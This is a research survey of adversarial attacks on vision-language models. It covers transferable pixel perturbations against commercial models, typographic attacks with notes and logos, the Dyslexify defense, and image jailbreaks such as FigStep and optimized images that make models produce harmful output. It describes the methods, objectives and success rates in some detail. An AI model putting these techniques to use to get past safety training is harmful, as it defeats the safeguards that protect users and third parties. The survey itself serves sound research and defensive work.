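At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for the current image xₜ and changes every pixel value by a small amount α. The projection Π then resets any value that has moved more than ε from the original picture to that limit. The attacker repeats this, often hundreds of times, so the direction of the steps can change with the gradient. To aim for a particular label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Current attacks on vision-language models use the same loop, with some refinements to the step, but replace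 the classification loss with a different objective.

### Attacking the vision encoder

An attacker who has the weights of a vision-language model can run this loop through the whole model, but the weights of most commercial models are secret. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes attacking only a vision encoder, which takes much less computation and does not require any of the model's text. The language model gets its information about the picture from the encoder, so if the encoder turns a photograph of an ostrich into vectors typical of an elephant, the language model can work correctly and still describe an elephant.

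An attacker who wants a particular description picks a second picture, the target image, and looks for a change δ that will

maximize cos(g(x + δ), g(x_target)) subject to max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where g is the image encoder of a surrogate model, usually a public version of CLIP. The altered photograph still looks like x, but its vector moves toward that of the target image. Using several surrogates at once makes it less likely that the change exploits a quirk of one of them. The attacker then shows the result to the model that is the actual target and asks for a description.

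Zhang and colleagues point out that, to work, the change has to affect the target model's own encoder, which may have a different design and training data, and the effect then has to survive the connector and the language model. They found that one reason this often fails is that models can rely on different parts of an image. When they marked the 20% of image patches that each model relied on most, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was only 0.16 and 0.10 between SigLIP and two versions of CLIP, and 0.11 even between LLaVA and a large CLIP encoder. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.11. A change concentrated on the patches that matter to the surrogate may therefore miss those that matter to the target.

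### From Bard to M-Attack

The method that Dong and colleagues used against Google's Bard in 2023 does badly against newer models. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reran it on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), it succeeded on only 4% to 7% of images. However, they counted an attack as successful only if the model described a chosen target, which is harder to achieve than any incorrect description.

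In 2025, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues introduced M-Attack and reported success rates of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. M-Attack repeatedly takes random crops of the altered picture and moves each crop's vector toward that of the target image. A pattern that works only when the encoder processes the whole picture in one exact position fails on these crops, so the change has to carry recognizable content from the target in many places.

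In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack on newer models with 1,000 pairs of pictures. Each model described both the altered picture and the target image. A separate language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as success. M-Attack succeeded 68.1% of the time on GPT-4o but only 23.0% on GPT-5.4, which looks like a large improvement in robustness.

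Much of that improvement disappeared against a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues' own method, PRAF-Attack, also matches features from intermediate layers of the surrogates and starts with a coarse version of the target. Its success rate was 92.5% on GPT-4o and 60.8% on GPT-5.4. Newer versions were not always harder to fool. The success rate fell from 81.3% on Gemini 2.5 to 70.2% on Gemini 3.1, but rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

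### O-Attack on 24 models

In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues published O-Attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, with still higher success rates. They suspected that earlier attacks transferred poorly because most matched the altered picture to the target only in the surrogate's final layer, where a change can fit that one model too closely.

To look for a better place, they passed 1,000 captioned pictures through two CLIP models and two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and compared the models' internal representations. They used centered kernel alignment, which amounts to listing how similar each pair of pictures is in one layer, doing the same for another layer, and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists after centering the data. A high value means that the two layers arrange the pictures similarly, even if their vectors have different lengths.

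In CLIP, images and captions agreed across several late layers, and some layers before the last matched InternVL-3.5 better than the last layer did. This fits the idea that separately trained models come to represent scenes in similar ways, which an attacker could then exploit in all of them. But the comparison covers only open models, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that such similarity alone does not guarantee that an attack will transfer.

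O-Attack therefore matches the target across a range of late layers. It also randomly disables parts of the surrogates during the search, so that the change cannot depend on any one internal pathway. Leaving aside a similar term for captions, the search maximizes

mean(r) − λ var(r)

where r is the similarity to the target for each combination of surrogate and cropped view, and λ is a positive constant. The mean rewards closeness to the target. The variance term penalizes changes that work very well on one surrogate and badly on another.

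The test used 1,000 ordinary photographs, 1,000 target images and a limit of 16/255 on pixel changes. Nie and colleagues computed every altered image on three CLIP models, without querying the model under attack. This took about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card. As in Wang and colleagues' test, an attack succeeded if the similarity rating was above 0.5. The table gives the success rates on ten commercial models for M-Attack, its 2026 successor M-Attack-V2 (the best earlier method on average) and O-Attack.

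| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 37.6% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.9% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
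| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 46.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

O-Attack's gain over M-Attack-V2 comes mostly from models that had resisted the earlier attack, especially GPT-5.4 and Step 3.7 Flash. It is hardly better on GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5. On 14 other widely used models, O-Attack averaged 81.7%, ranging from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6. It is unclear from the experiment why Seed 2.0 was the most robust of the 24 models, but even there O-Attack did better than the earlier attacks in the comparison, none of which had exceeded 23.4%.

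The 83.2% on Qwen3.5 is notable because that model was trained on mixed text, images and video and does not just reuse CLIP. Even with joint training, it evidently represents images similarly enough to CLIP for the attack to work. We can't infer from this result whether the attack would work on models with no separate encoder.

Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of an ostrich, and all 19 models whose answers they display described people riding an elephant. But the attack often adds the target image's main subject to a model's description without entirely removing the original scene. When they altered a picture of a toy fire engine to match geese on water, many models reported ducks or geese beside a colorful dock or boat, and one described a Canada goose in front of a play structure shaped like a fire truck. For a motorboat picture altered to match sheep in a field, models often described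 sheep in a vehicle, and some mentioned the Yamaha logo from the original.

#### Questions, reasoning and smaller budgets

A model asked to describe an image can mention whatever stands out, so Nie and colleagues also asked specific questions about 300 other photographs from the question-answering dataset VQA v2.0. The score gives partial credit for answers that only some human annotators gave. Averaged over six commercial models, it fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% on altered ones. GPT-5.4's score fell from 69.6% to 21.9%. Any wrong answer lowers the score, even one unrelated to the target, so these figures measure lost accuracy rather than control over the answer. They also show that the alterations work under prompts they weren't optimized for. The altered images made models less accurate at content moderation as well.

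Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, and more reasoning did not consistently lower the attacks' success rates. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. They take this as evidence that reasoning can make the error worse, and they show a picture that fools the model only when it reasons. The rates appear to come from about 100 pictures, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. The lack of a clear benefit is better supported, and it makes sense if the model is reasoning from vectors that already represent the wrong scene.

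A smaller budget made much more difference. On six of the commercial models, O-Attack averaged 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, it succeeded 25% of the time on Kimi K2.5, 40% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 52% on GPT-5.4. The figures for each model at the two smaller budgets are all whole numbers, so they probably also come from about 100 pictures each, but the fall is far too large to be noise. M-Attack reached only 12.2% at 8/255, and O-Attack is a clear advance at every budget.

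With only one or two CLIP models as surrogates instead of three, the attack's average on the six models ranged from 60.0% to 74.9%. An earlier attack that used the same three surrogates as the full version averaged 46.2%. Most of the progress seems to come from using public encoders better rather than using more of them.

### VISTA

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's VISTA, published in October 2026, addresses the mismatch that Zhang and colleagues describe. To estimate which parts of a picture matter, VISTA covers one part at a time with a gray patch and records how a model's answers to questions about the picture change. Some questions are neutral, and others suggest the content of the target image, to find where the model is easiest to mislead. VISTA then concentrates the pixel changes on the sensitive parts, using gradients from eight surrogate encoders.

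The two versions differ in which model answers the questions. In VISTA-Proxy, the open model Qwen3-VL answers them, and the target model receives no queries until the picture is finished. In VISTA-Victim, the target model answers 121 questions for each picture. Both versions compute the pixel changes on the surrogates. The main test used 100 pairs of pictures per model, a budget of 16/255 and a success threshold of 0.3. The last two columns of the table show results for VISTA-Victim under stricter thresholds.

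| Model | VISTA-Proxy | VISTA-Victim | VISTA-Victim, threshold 0.5 | VISTA-Victim, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% | 69% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% | 59% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% | 31% | 11% |

Querying the target added only four to six points, so keeping a model's internal workings secret, or even limiting queries, would have done little to protect it. On GPT-5 and Gemini, however, a test on 100 pictures did not show that VISTA was better than older methods, and M-Attack reached 96% and 81%. VISTA's advantage was on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where its closest competitor reached 20% and M-Attack 9%. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the map of sensitive regions from VISTA-Victim, its success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19%.

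Smaller perturbation budgets also made VISTA less effective. At 8/255, VISTA-Victim still succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-5 but only 46% on Gemini, and no method in the comparison exceeded 5% on Claude. At 4/255, VISTA-Victim's success rate fell to 26% on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini and 1% on Claude.

VISTA-Proxy also worked on models that reason before answering. It fooled OpenAI's o3 81% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode 57% of the time. It fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking 60% of the time, compared with 64% without it. This agrees with the O-Attack result that reasoning makes little difference.

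### What the success rates measure

All of these rates depend on a language model that compares two descriptions. Nie and colleagues instructed their judge to give a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 when the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or miss details, and between 0.3 and 0.5 when they share only a related theme. The lower threshold in the VISTA study may therefore count rather loose matches as successes. In a separate check for three keywords from the target, GPT-5's description contained or implied at least one in 88% of the VISTA-Proxy cases, but all three in only 19%.

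The judge's matches seem to be mostly real, though. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three people assess 300 VISTA-Proxy results without seeing the judge's verdicts. The majority found a match with the target in 77.7% of cases and the judge in 79.3%, and their verdicts agreed in 93.7% of cases. The weak attacks in these studies also serve as a control. COA, an older method, succeeded on average 0.6% of the time on the ten commercial models that Nie and colleagues tested. That figure would be much higher if the judge often found similarities between unrelated scenes.

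The changes may not be invisible. A budget of 16/255 lets O-Attack change each color value by up to about 6% of its range. Its typical change is about 4.3%, between six and seven times the average change that fooled AlexNet in 2013. Nie and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, but they measured the size of the changes and did not ask people whether they could see them. When they amplified the changes, outlines of objects from the target image appeared. Some models' descriptions also mentioned oddities, with Seed 2.0 calling one picture "distorted" and "glitched" and Gemini calling another a surreal composite.

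If the pixel changes amount to a faint overlay of the target, the finding is somewhat different from the one in 2013. A model that answers "geese" because the picture contains a faint goose has detected something that is really there but given it too much weight. People would presumably still say the picture shows a toy fire engine, so the model is wrong either way. But the results at 8/255 are better evidence of a gap between human and machine vision than those at 16/255, and at 8/255 the strongest attack in the comparison worked about half the time.

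Different research groups also get very different results for the same attack. Nie and colleagues measured a 42.8% success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Wang and colleagues measured 44.2% on what they call Claude 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy got 9%, even though their threshold was more lenient. That gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 100, so the setups must differ in some other way. VISTA's large lead on Claude may therefore partly reflect a test in which the older attacks did unusually badly. M-Attack-V2 scored 66.7% on Gemini 3.1 in one study and 43.8% in another. The name "Gemini 3.1" covers more than one model, which may partly explain the difference.

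Some of the "frontier" models in the O-Attack study are smaller or cheaper variants, so not all of the high rates are for a company's best model. In the study's list of models, Gemini 3.1 is the Flash-Lite version, Claude 4.6 is Sonnet rather than the larger Opus, and Seed 2.0 is the Lite version. The main results refer to Grok 4.3, but the list has only Grok 4.1 Fast. The tests on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 partly make up for the lack of larger models, since O-Attack still fooled GPT-5.5 in 64% to 70% of cases at the two effort levels mentioned above. Those two and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest models from their companies in the three studies, which do not cover the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families.

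## Written words that override the object in the picture

A typographic attack requires only a pen and paper, whereas an adversarial image takes computation and usually a surrogate model. CLIP learned from web images and their captions, and Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* that such captions often repeat words visible in the picture. CLIP therefore learned to read, but it also learned that a visible word is a good guide to the caption, which is the weakness the attack exploits.

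### Neurons for words and pictures

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines what single neurons in CLIP respond to. Each neuron outputs one number for later layers to use. For each neuron, the researchers used gradients to adjust an image to make that number as high as possible, and they also collected existing pictures that produced high values. One neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, according to OpenAI's announcement. Another responds to thanks in English, French, German and Spanish, as Rohin Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research.

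If a word and a photograph activate the same neuron, later layers can't distinguish the two from that neuron's output alone. One finance neuron in CLIP responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and placing dollar signs over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. CLIP correctly labeled an apple "Granny Smith", but labeled it "iPod" with near certainty when a note with that word was attached. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was using text to classify images and suggested studying this as an attack.

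### Stickers against pixel changes

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Stanislav Fort's *Pixels still beat text* (2021) compared these notes with small pixel changes. Fort pasted scans of handwritten class names onto photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. CLIP classified 87.37% of the plain test photographs correctly, and all 10,000 when each had the correct name pasted on it.

Fort found that a sticker naming the correct class did not make a photograph harder to attack. Pixel changes that were hard to see still moved the photograph into another class, typically in under 100 gradient steps. They also worked when a sticker had already changed the answer. In one example, a "deer" sticker made CLIP label a bird "deer", and a pixel attack then made it answer "automobile" with 98% confidence. Confidence was still 96% when Fort left the sticker untouched and changed only the pixels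 around it. When he changed only the sticker's pixels, the attack often failed, perhaps because the sticker is small.

The title of Fort's post is a little stronger than his evidence. When he added another sticker after the pixel attack, the answer changed back. He could repeat this many times, and the most recent attack usually determined the answer. He reports accuracy with the correct stickers for the whole test set, but gives only examples of the pixel attacks, with no success rate or perturbation budget. The pixel attack also used CLIP's gradients, whereas anyone can write a note, and OpenAI had found that photographs of real handwritten notes often fool the model.

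### Whether "iPod" is a mistake

Shah objected to treating the apple result as an elementary mistake. CLIP's task was to complete a caption such as "an image of ..." with one ImageNet class. It might represent an apple with a note that reads "iPod" and still have to choose one name. CLIP's near certainty is weak evidence against this possibility, because its scale factor can turn a small lead in similarity into very high confidence.

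The writer Gwern Branwen went further in a reply to Shah, calling these results attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible". He considered CLIP's ability to read a strength, and he noted that single-word class names are often ambiguous, as with "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. He also linked to demonstrations in which better captions made the attacks much less effective. Shah accepted these as evidence that CLIP does represent both the apple and the note.

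Better captions don't fully solve the problem, however. A caption that mentions a note helps only if the person writing the list expects a note. Goh and colleagues also confirmed the attacks on linear probes trained on CLIP's image vectors, which use no captions. When Qraitem and colleagues described the misleading text or logo in the prompt, the success rates of their attacks fell by at most 15%. "Granny Smith" was also already on the list of classes, so CLIP had a correct answer available.

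Vision-language models offer a better test because a user can ask them specifically about the object. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took the photographs, which cover 660 objects and 206 words. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph and painted over the word, leaving the note in place. They asked each model what entity the image depicted and offered two answers, such as "clock" for the object and "taxi" for the word. The table shows how often each model chose the object. Guessing would give 50%.

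| Model | Blank note | Word on note |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

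The LLaVA results support part of Shah's argument. All three versions use the same OpenAI image encoder. When Westerhoff and colleagues tested that encoder alone, by comparing each photograph with captions for the object and the word, it chose the object only 33.9% of the time. Connected to a language model with 34 billion parameters, it supported the right answer 84.9% of the time, so its output must contain a good deal of information about the object. (The comparison is not exact, because caption matching uses a single summary vector and LLaVA uses vectors for the separate patches.)

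The 7B and 13B versions received the same kind of input and a plain question about the object, yet they chose the written word about four times in ten. This seems clearly to be an error. The single-word class list can't explain it, since the correct object was one of only two options.

The 34B version was better both at reading text and at not confusing text with objects, so its advantage did not come from failing to read the notes. On TextVQA, a separate test of questions about text in images, it scored 69.3%, compared with 66.9% for the 13B version and 63.8% to 65.2% for two 7B versions. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can compensate for a vulnerable encoder. But larger models did not always do better. Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B did worse than the much smaller LLaVA 34B. The LLaVA versions also use different families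 of language model, so size may not be the only cause of the improvement.

When the researchers added the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt, the models remained about as vulnerable as before.

GPT-4o still got about 37 of the 1,162 photographs wrong, compared with about 6 when the notes were blank. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, is the newest commercial model in the test, and no published study seems to have repeated it on the GPT-5 or GPT-6 families or on later Claude models. More recent work has turned to attacks that use written instructions, which matter more for agents. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports that typed instructions worked about five times as well as instructions placed in an image on GPT-4o, about twice as well on Claude, and about equally well on Qwen3-VL and Mistral. These results don't show how often a newer model would misidentify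 an object because of a written note.

### Why some encoders are more vulnerable

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested 99 CLIP-type models, which match images with captions and don't write answers. Handwritten words lowered their accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and words typed digitally onto the same notes lowered it by 36. Studies that test CLIP with pasted text may therefore somewhat overstate the danger from real notes. Typed and handwritten words had similar effects on vision-language models, though, and the researchers consider typed words a good substitute.

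The results for models with little training fit the idea that the weakness comes from learning to read. Two of the 99 models share a network design, ViT-B/32, and learned from web data that the DataComp project filtered in the same way. One processed 128 million training examples and the other 13 billion. The first chose the object in 89.8% of photographs with a blank note and 90.6% of those with a word, so the words had no harmful effect. The second chose the object in 98.9% of photographs with a blank note but only 79.3% of those with a word. Presumably the first model had not learned to read well enough to be misled.

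Which data a model is trained on also matters, even when the amount stays the same. A ViT-B/16 model trained on an unfiltered collection of web images chose the object 88.7% of the time despite the words. A model trained on only the image-caption pairs from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering with a vulnerable model passes on its weakness. This makes sense if CLIP gives high ratings to pictures whose captions repeat the words shown in the picture, because the filter would then keep more of them.

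Vulnerability did not vary consistently with encoder size. Qraitem and colleagues found that text fooled larger encoders more often, which they attribute to those encoders' better ability to read. But the largest of their three encoders also divided images into the smallest patches. In Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, encoders with smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, while the number of parameters had no clear relationship with vulnerability. Smaller patches may make small writing easier to read.

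Researchers tried replacing the vulnerable encoder in one vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, but this did not fix the problem. When the encoders were tested alone, written words lowered the new one's accuracy by only 25 points, compared with 65 for the original. Yet LLaVA trained with the new encoder chose the object in 45.5% of photographs with words, compared with 54.7% for the original LLaVA. Its accuracy with blank notes was also lower, at 89.7% compared with 97.2%. The researchers used one small language model and did not tune the training settings, so a better encoder might still help.

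### Choosing the word or logo

The words in SCAM are unrelated to the objects beside them, but an attacker can choose words more carefully. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, considered an attacker who submits many images to a system with a gatekeeper, a person or program that looks for suspicious input. The gatekeeper can't reject every image with text, because about half the images in one widely used web collection contain some. But it might notice the same word on hundreds of images.

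The researchers therefore used each word only once, pairing 579 photographs that a CLIP model classified correctly with 579 one-word class names. Their best method computes the cosine similarity between a photograph's vector and the vector of every unused word, then picks the closest word other than the correct label. This raised the success rate by 21% over random pairing.

Some of the closest words are unsurprising, such as "lycaenid", a type of butterfly, for a dragonfly and "ballplayer" for a baseball. The closest word for a pizza was "sidewinder", a snake, which presumably reflects a flaw in how CLIP arranges its vectors. The study counts any wrong label as a success, even one that differs from the written word. Some successes may therefore be small errors between similar classes, although confusing two road signs could still be dangerous.

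Wang, Zhao and Larson then tested the words chosen with CLIP on InstructBLIP, a vision-language model with a similar encoder. InstructBLIP had to choose between the true label and the written word. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 39% with the chosen words, and from 62% to 49% with random ones. The model was only slightly better than guessing even before the attack, so the result with random words could reflect confusion, but at 39% it was choosing the written word more often than the object.

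Text can make a model choose the wrong class without naming that class. Qraitem and colleagues searched a large collection of web images for text fragments and logos that CLIP-type models associate with a class by accident. They collected about 87,000 candidates, removed text that spelled out a class name, and pasted the rest at random positions onto a few photographs from other classes. They kept the candidates that most often produced the intended wrong class, then looked for the best position, which was usually the top middle of the picture.

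The word "Senors" made models more likely to label a person a senior. Red-and-white designs, which resemble the Japanese flag, made them more likely to place a photograph in Japan. Text fragments or logos about a tenth of the image's size succeeded up to 90% of the time in some settings, and combinations of the two came close to 100%. Text was the most effective and logos without text the least, but logos were also the hardest to counter by describing them in the prompt. The attacks often transferred between models, though less well to SigLIP, which has a different training objective.

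The researchers counted a success only if the model still classified the photograph correctly when a plain mask covered the same area, so the logo did not work by hiding something important. But the tasks included judging a person's age, whether someone was smiling and which country a photograph came from. The visual evidence for these judgments is often weaker than the evidence for identifying an apple, so a misleading clue may have more influence.

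An attacker can also make the text look as if it belongs in the scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes an earlier system called SceneTAP, which uses a language model to plan what the text says and where it goes. SceneTAP's text misled leading vision-language models in physical settings while looking natural to people.

### Dyslexify

If reading causes the problem, one possible defense is to make the model worse at reading. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found the parts of CLIP that carry text information into its summary of an image and switched them off, without retraining the model. In the transformer versions of CLIP they used, a vector called the cls token gathers information from all the image patches, layer by layer, and CLIP compares its final value with the captions. Attention heads move information from the patches into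 the cls token, and each head gives some patches more weight than others. A model has between 144 and 576 heads, depending on its size.

The researchers first looked for the layers where text information enters. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and pasted the name of a wrong class onto each one. At every layer, they trained one linear probe to identify the object from the cls token and another to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the network. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half to over 99% at the end in every model. The same vector therefore holds information about both the object and the word, which also bears on Shah's argument.

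Next, they looked for the heads responsible. They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

T = sum over images of (attention on text patches / attention on all patches)

A high score means the head takes its information mostly from the part of the picture with the writing. Only a few heads scored far above average, all in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve sharply just after them.

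The procedure then goes through the heads from the highest score down. It sets each head's contribution to the cls token to zero and measures accuracy on photographs with and without pasted words. The head stays off only if accuracy on the photographs with words improves. The procedure stops when accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model, and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model.

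Hufe and colleagues also checked that these heads cause the errors. A head that directs its attention to the cls token itself instead of to the patches passes on little from the picture. When the researchers raised the share of attention going to the cls token in the selected heads, the written words influenced the answer less, and when they lowered that share, the words influenced it more.

The table shows the accuracy of five sizes of CLIP, from smallest to largest, on photographs with a wrong class name pasted on them. The last column shows accuracy with a simpler defense, in which a program finds text in the image and blurs it.

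| Model | No defense | Dyslexify | Blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Dyslexify's largest gain was 22.06 percentage points, on ViT-G. Accuracy on the same kinds of photographs without pasted words changed by less than one point in every model, and in ViT-B it went up slightly. The defense also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three older collections with real handwritten notes. In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

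The altered models are worse at reading. On a test of recognizing printed words from a short list of options, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Across all model sizes and two list lengths, the loss ranged from about 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading it, which rules out most general assistants.

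Blurring the text was more effective for every model and barely affected accuracy on ordinary photographs. But it has to run on every image, while Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no computation afterward. Blurring also destroys any text the user wanted the model to read.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defense. They argue that such attacks aren't feasible because an attacker can't follow a gradient from one written word to another. But an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions without gradients and keep whatever works. Both Qraitem and colleagues and Wang, Zhao and Larson found effective text by searching. The gains in the table may therefore shrink against an attacker who knows about the defense.

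It is also unclear how much Dyslexify would help a vision-language model, because it keeps text information out of the cls token but not out of the patch vectors that models such as LLaVA use.

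## Images that make a model drop its safety training

An image jailbreak can make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, even if the model still describes the picture correctly. Refusals come from safety training, in which developers show a language model examples of good answers and then reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. Many early vision-language models were built by attaching a vision encoder to a language model that had learned to refuse from text alone. Attackers could then manipulate images as well as text, and searching for a successful attack proved easier with images.

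### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A language model converts each token into a vector. The gradient shows which way to move that vector to make a given answer more likely, but the moved vector almost never matches a token, so a text attacker has to swap in real tokens and test the results. A pixel value has 256 levels, close enough to continuous that a small step along the gradient still gives a valid picture.

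An image also gives an attacker far more possibilities than text does. In MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model from 2023, a color image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up as much of the model's context as 32 tokens of text. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 10¹²⁸ texts of that length. The number of possible images is about 10 to the power of 362,507.

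Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used both text and images to try to make language models produce toxic phrases chosen in advance. They counted any output that contained the phrase as a success. The better of their two text attacks could add 30 tokens to the prompt. Against GPT-2, which had no safety training, it succeeded 67% of the time when those tokens came before the user's question and 84% when they came after it. Against Vicuna, whose training discouraged toxic output, the rates were 6% and 8%. Even these rates include a reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking.

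The low rates could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attack was weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on problems they knew had a solution. They used brute force to find texts that made GPT-2 produce a rare word, then ran the attack on the same task. It found any text with the same effect in only 11% of cases, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failures against Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that the model was robust.

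With images, Carlini and colleagues succeeded every time, making all four models they attacked (LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4) produce the chosen phrases. They started from random noise, set no practical limit on the pixel changes and followed the gradient for at most 500 steps. LLaVA needed changes only about a fifth to a third as large as the others did, although all four models work in a similar way. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed.

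### One image for many requests

An attacker can use the same image for many requests. Qi and colleagues adjusted an image to raise the probability of 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful requests, many of them on unrelated subjects. They collected ten answers to each request from MiniGPT-4 and checked by hand whether the model had complied. The table shows how often it did.

| Input added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
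|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered image, budget 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimized image, no budget | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimized text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The model produced more disinformation and violent content even though the 66 sentences were about neither. Qi and colleagues compare their method to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by adjusting its input without changing its weights. A small sample of harmful writing was enough to make the model more harmful in general. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and worked less well, although Qi and colleagues warn that better search methods could narrow the gap.

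MiniGPT-4 complied with half of the requests about violence and crime even when the image was harmless, so a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had more thorough safety training, is a better test. Qi and colleagues gave this model 1,225 text openings known to provoke toxic continuations. The share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% without an attack to 52.3% with an optimized image.

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) used optimized images to control models in other ways. In one test, the image made a model repeat the user's text between randomly chosen words, which would be more useful to a third party than to the user. Attacks starting from five random photographs succeeded 90% of the time on average. In another variant, the researchers optimized only a patch that could appear at different places in the picture. Readable words from the target output, such as "malware"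 and "download", often emerged in the patch, apparently because the optimization had found the much simpler method of writing the words in the picture.

Optimized images still make small open models drop their safety training. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes tests on BLIP-2, a research model, in which altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. An altered picture of a stoplight, for example, led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket.

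### Requests written inside the picture

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) puts the harmful request in the picture as readable text, without optimizing any pixels, and pairs it with an innocent-looking typed message. The method resembles a typographic attack, except that the model reads the words correctly and fails to refuse, rather than confusing a word with an object. The usual explanation is that safety training covered typed requests better than requests in images. The same sentence produces different vectors when it arrives through the vision encoder, and the model may understand it well enough to answer without treating it as something to refuse.

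If that explanation is right, the method can work only on models that read fairly well. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this. It tested several attacks on 17 models, and five people judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. Nearly all of the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test apparently used 40 requests. MiniGPT-4 complied 32.5% of the time without any attack but only 22.5% when the request was written in a picture, presumably because it often couldn't read the text. For two later open models, writing the request in a picture raised compliance, from 5% to 37.5% for NVLM-D 72B and from 10% to 37.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision.

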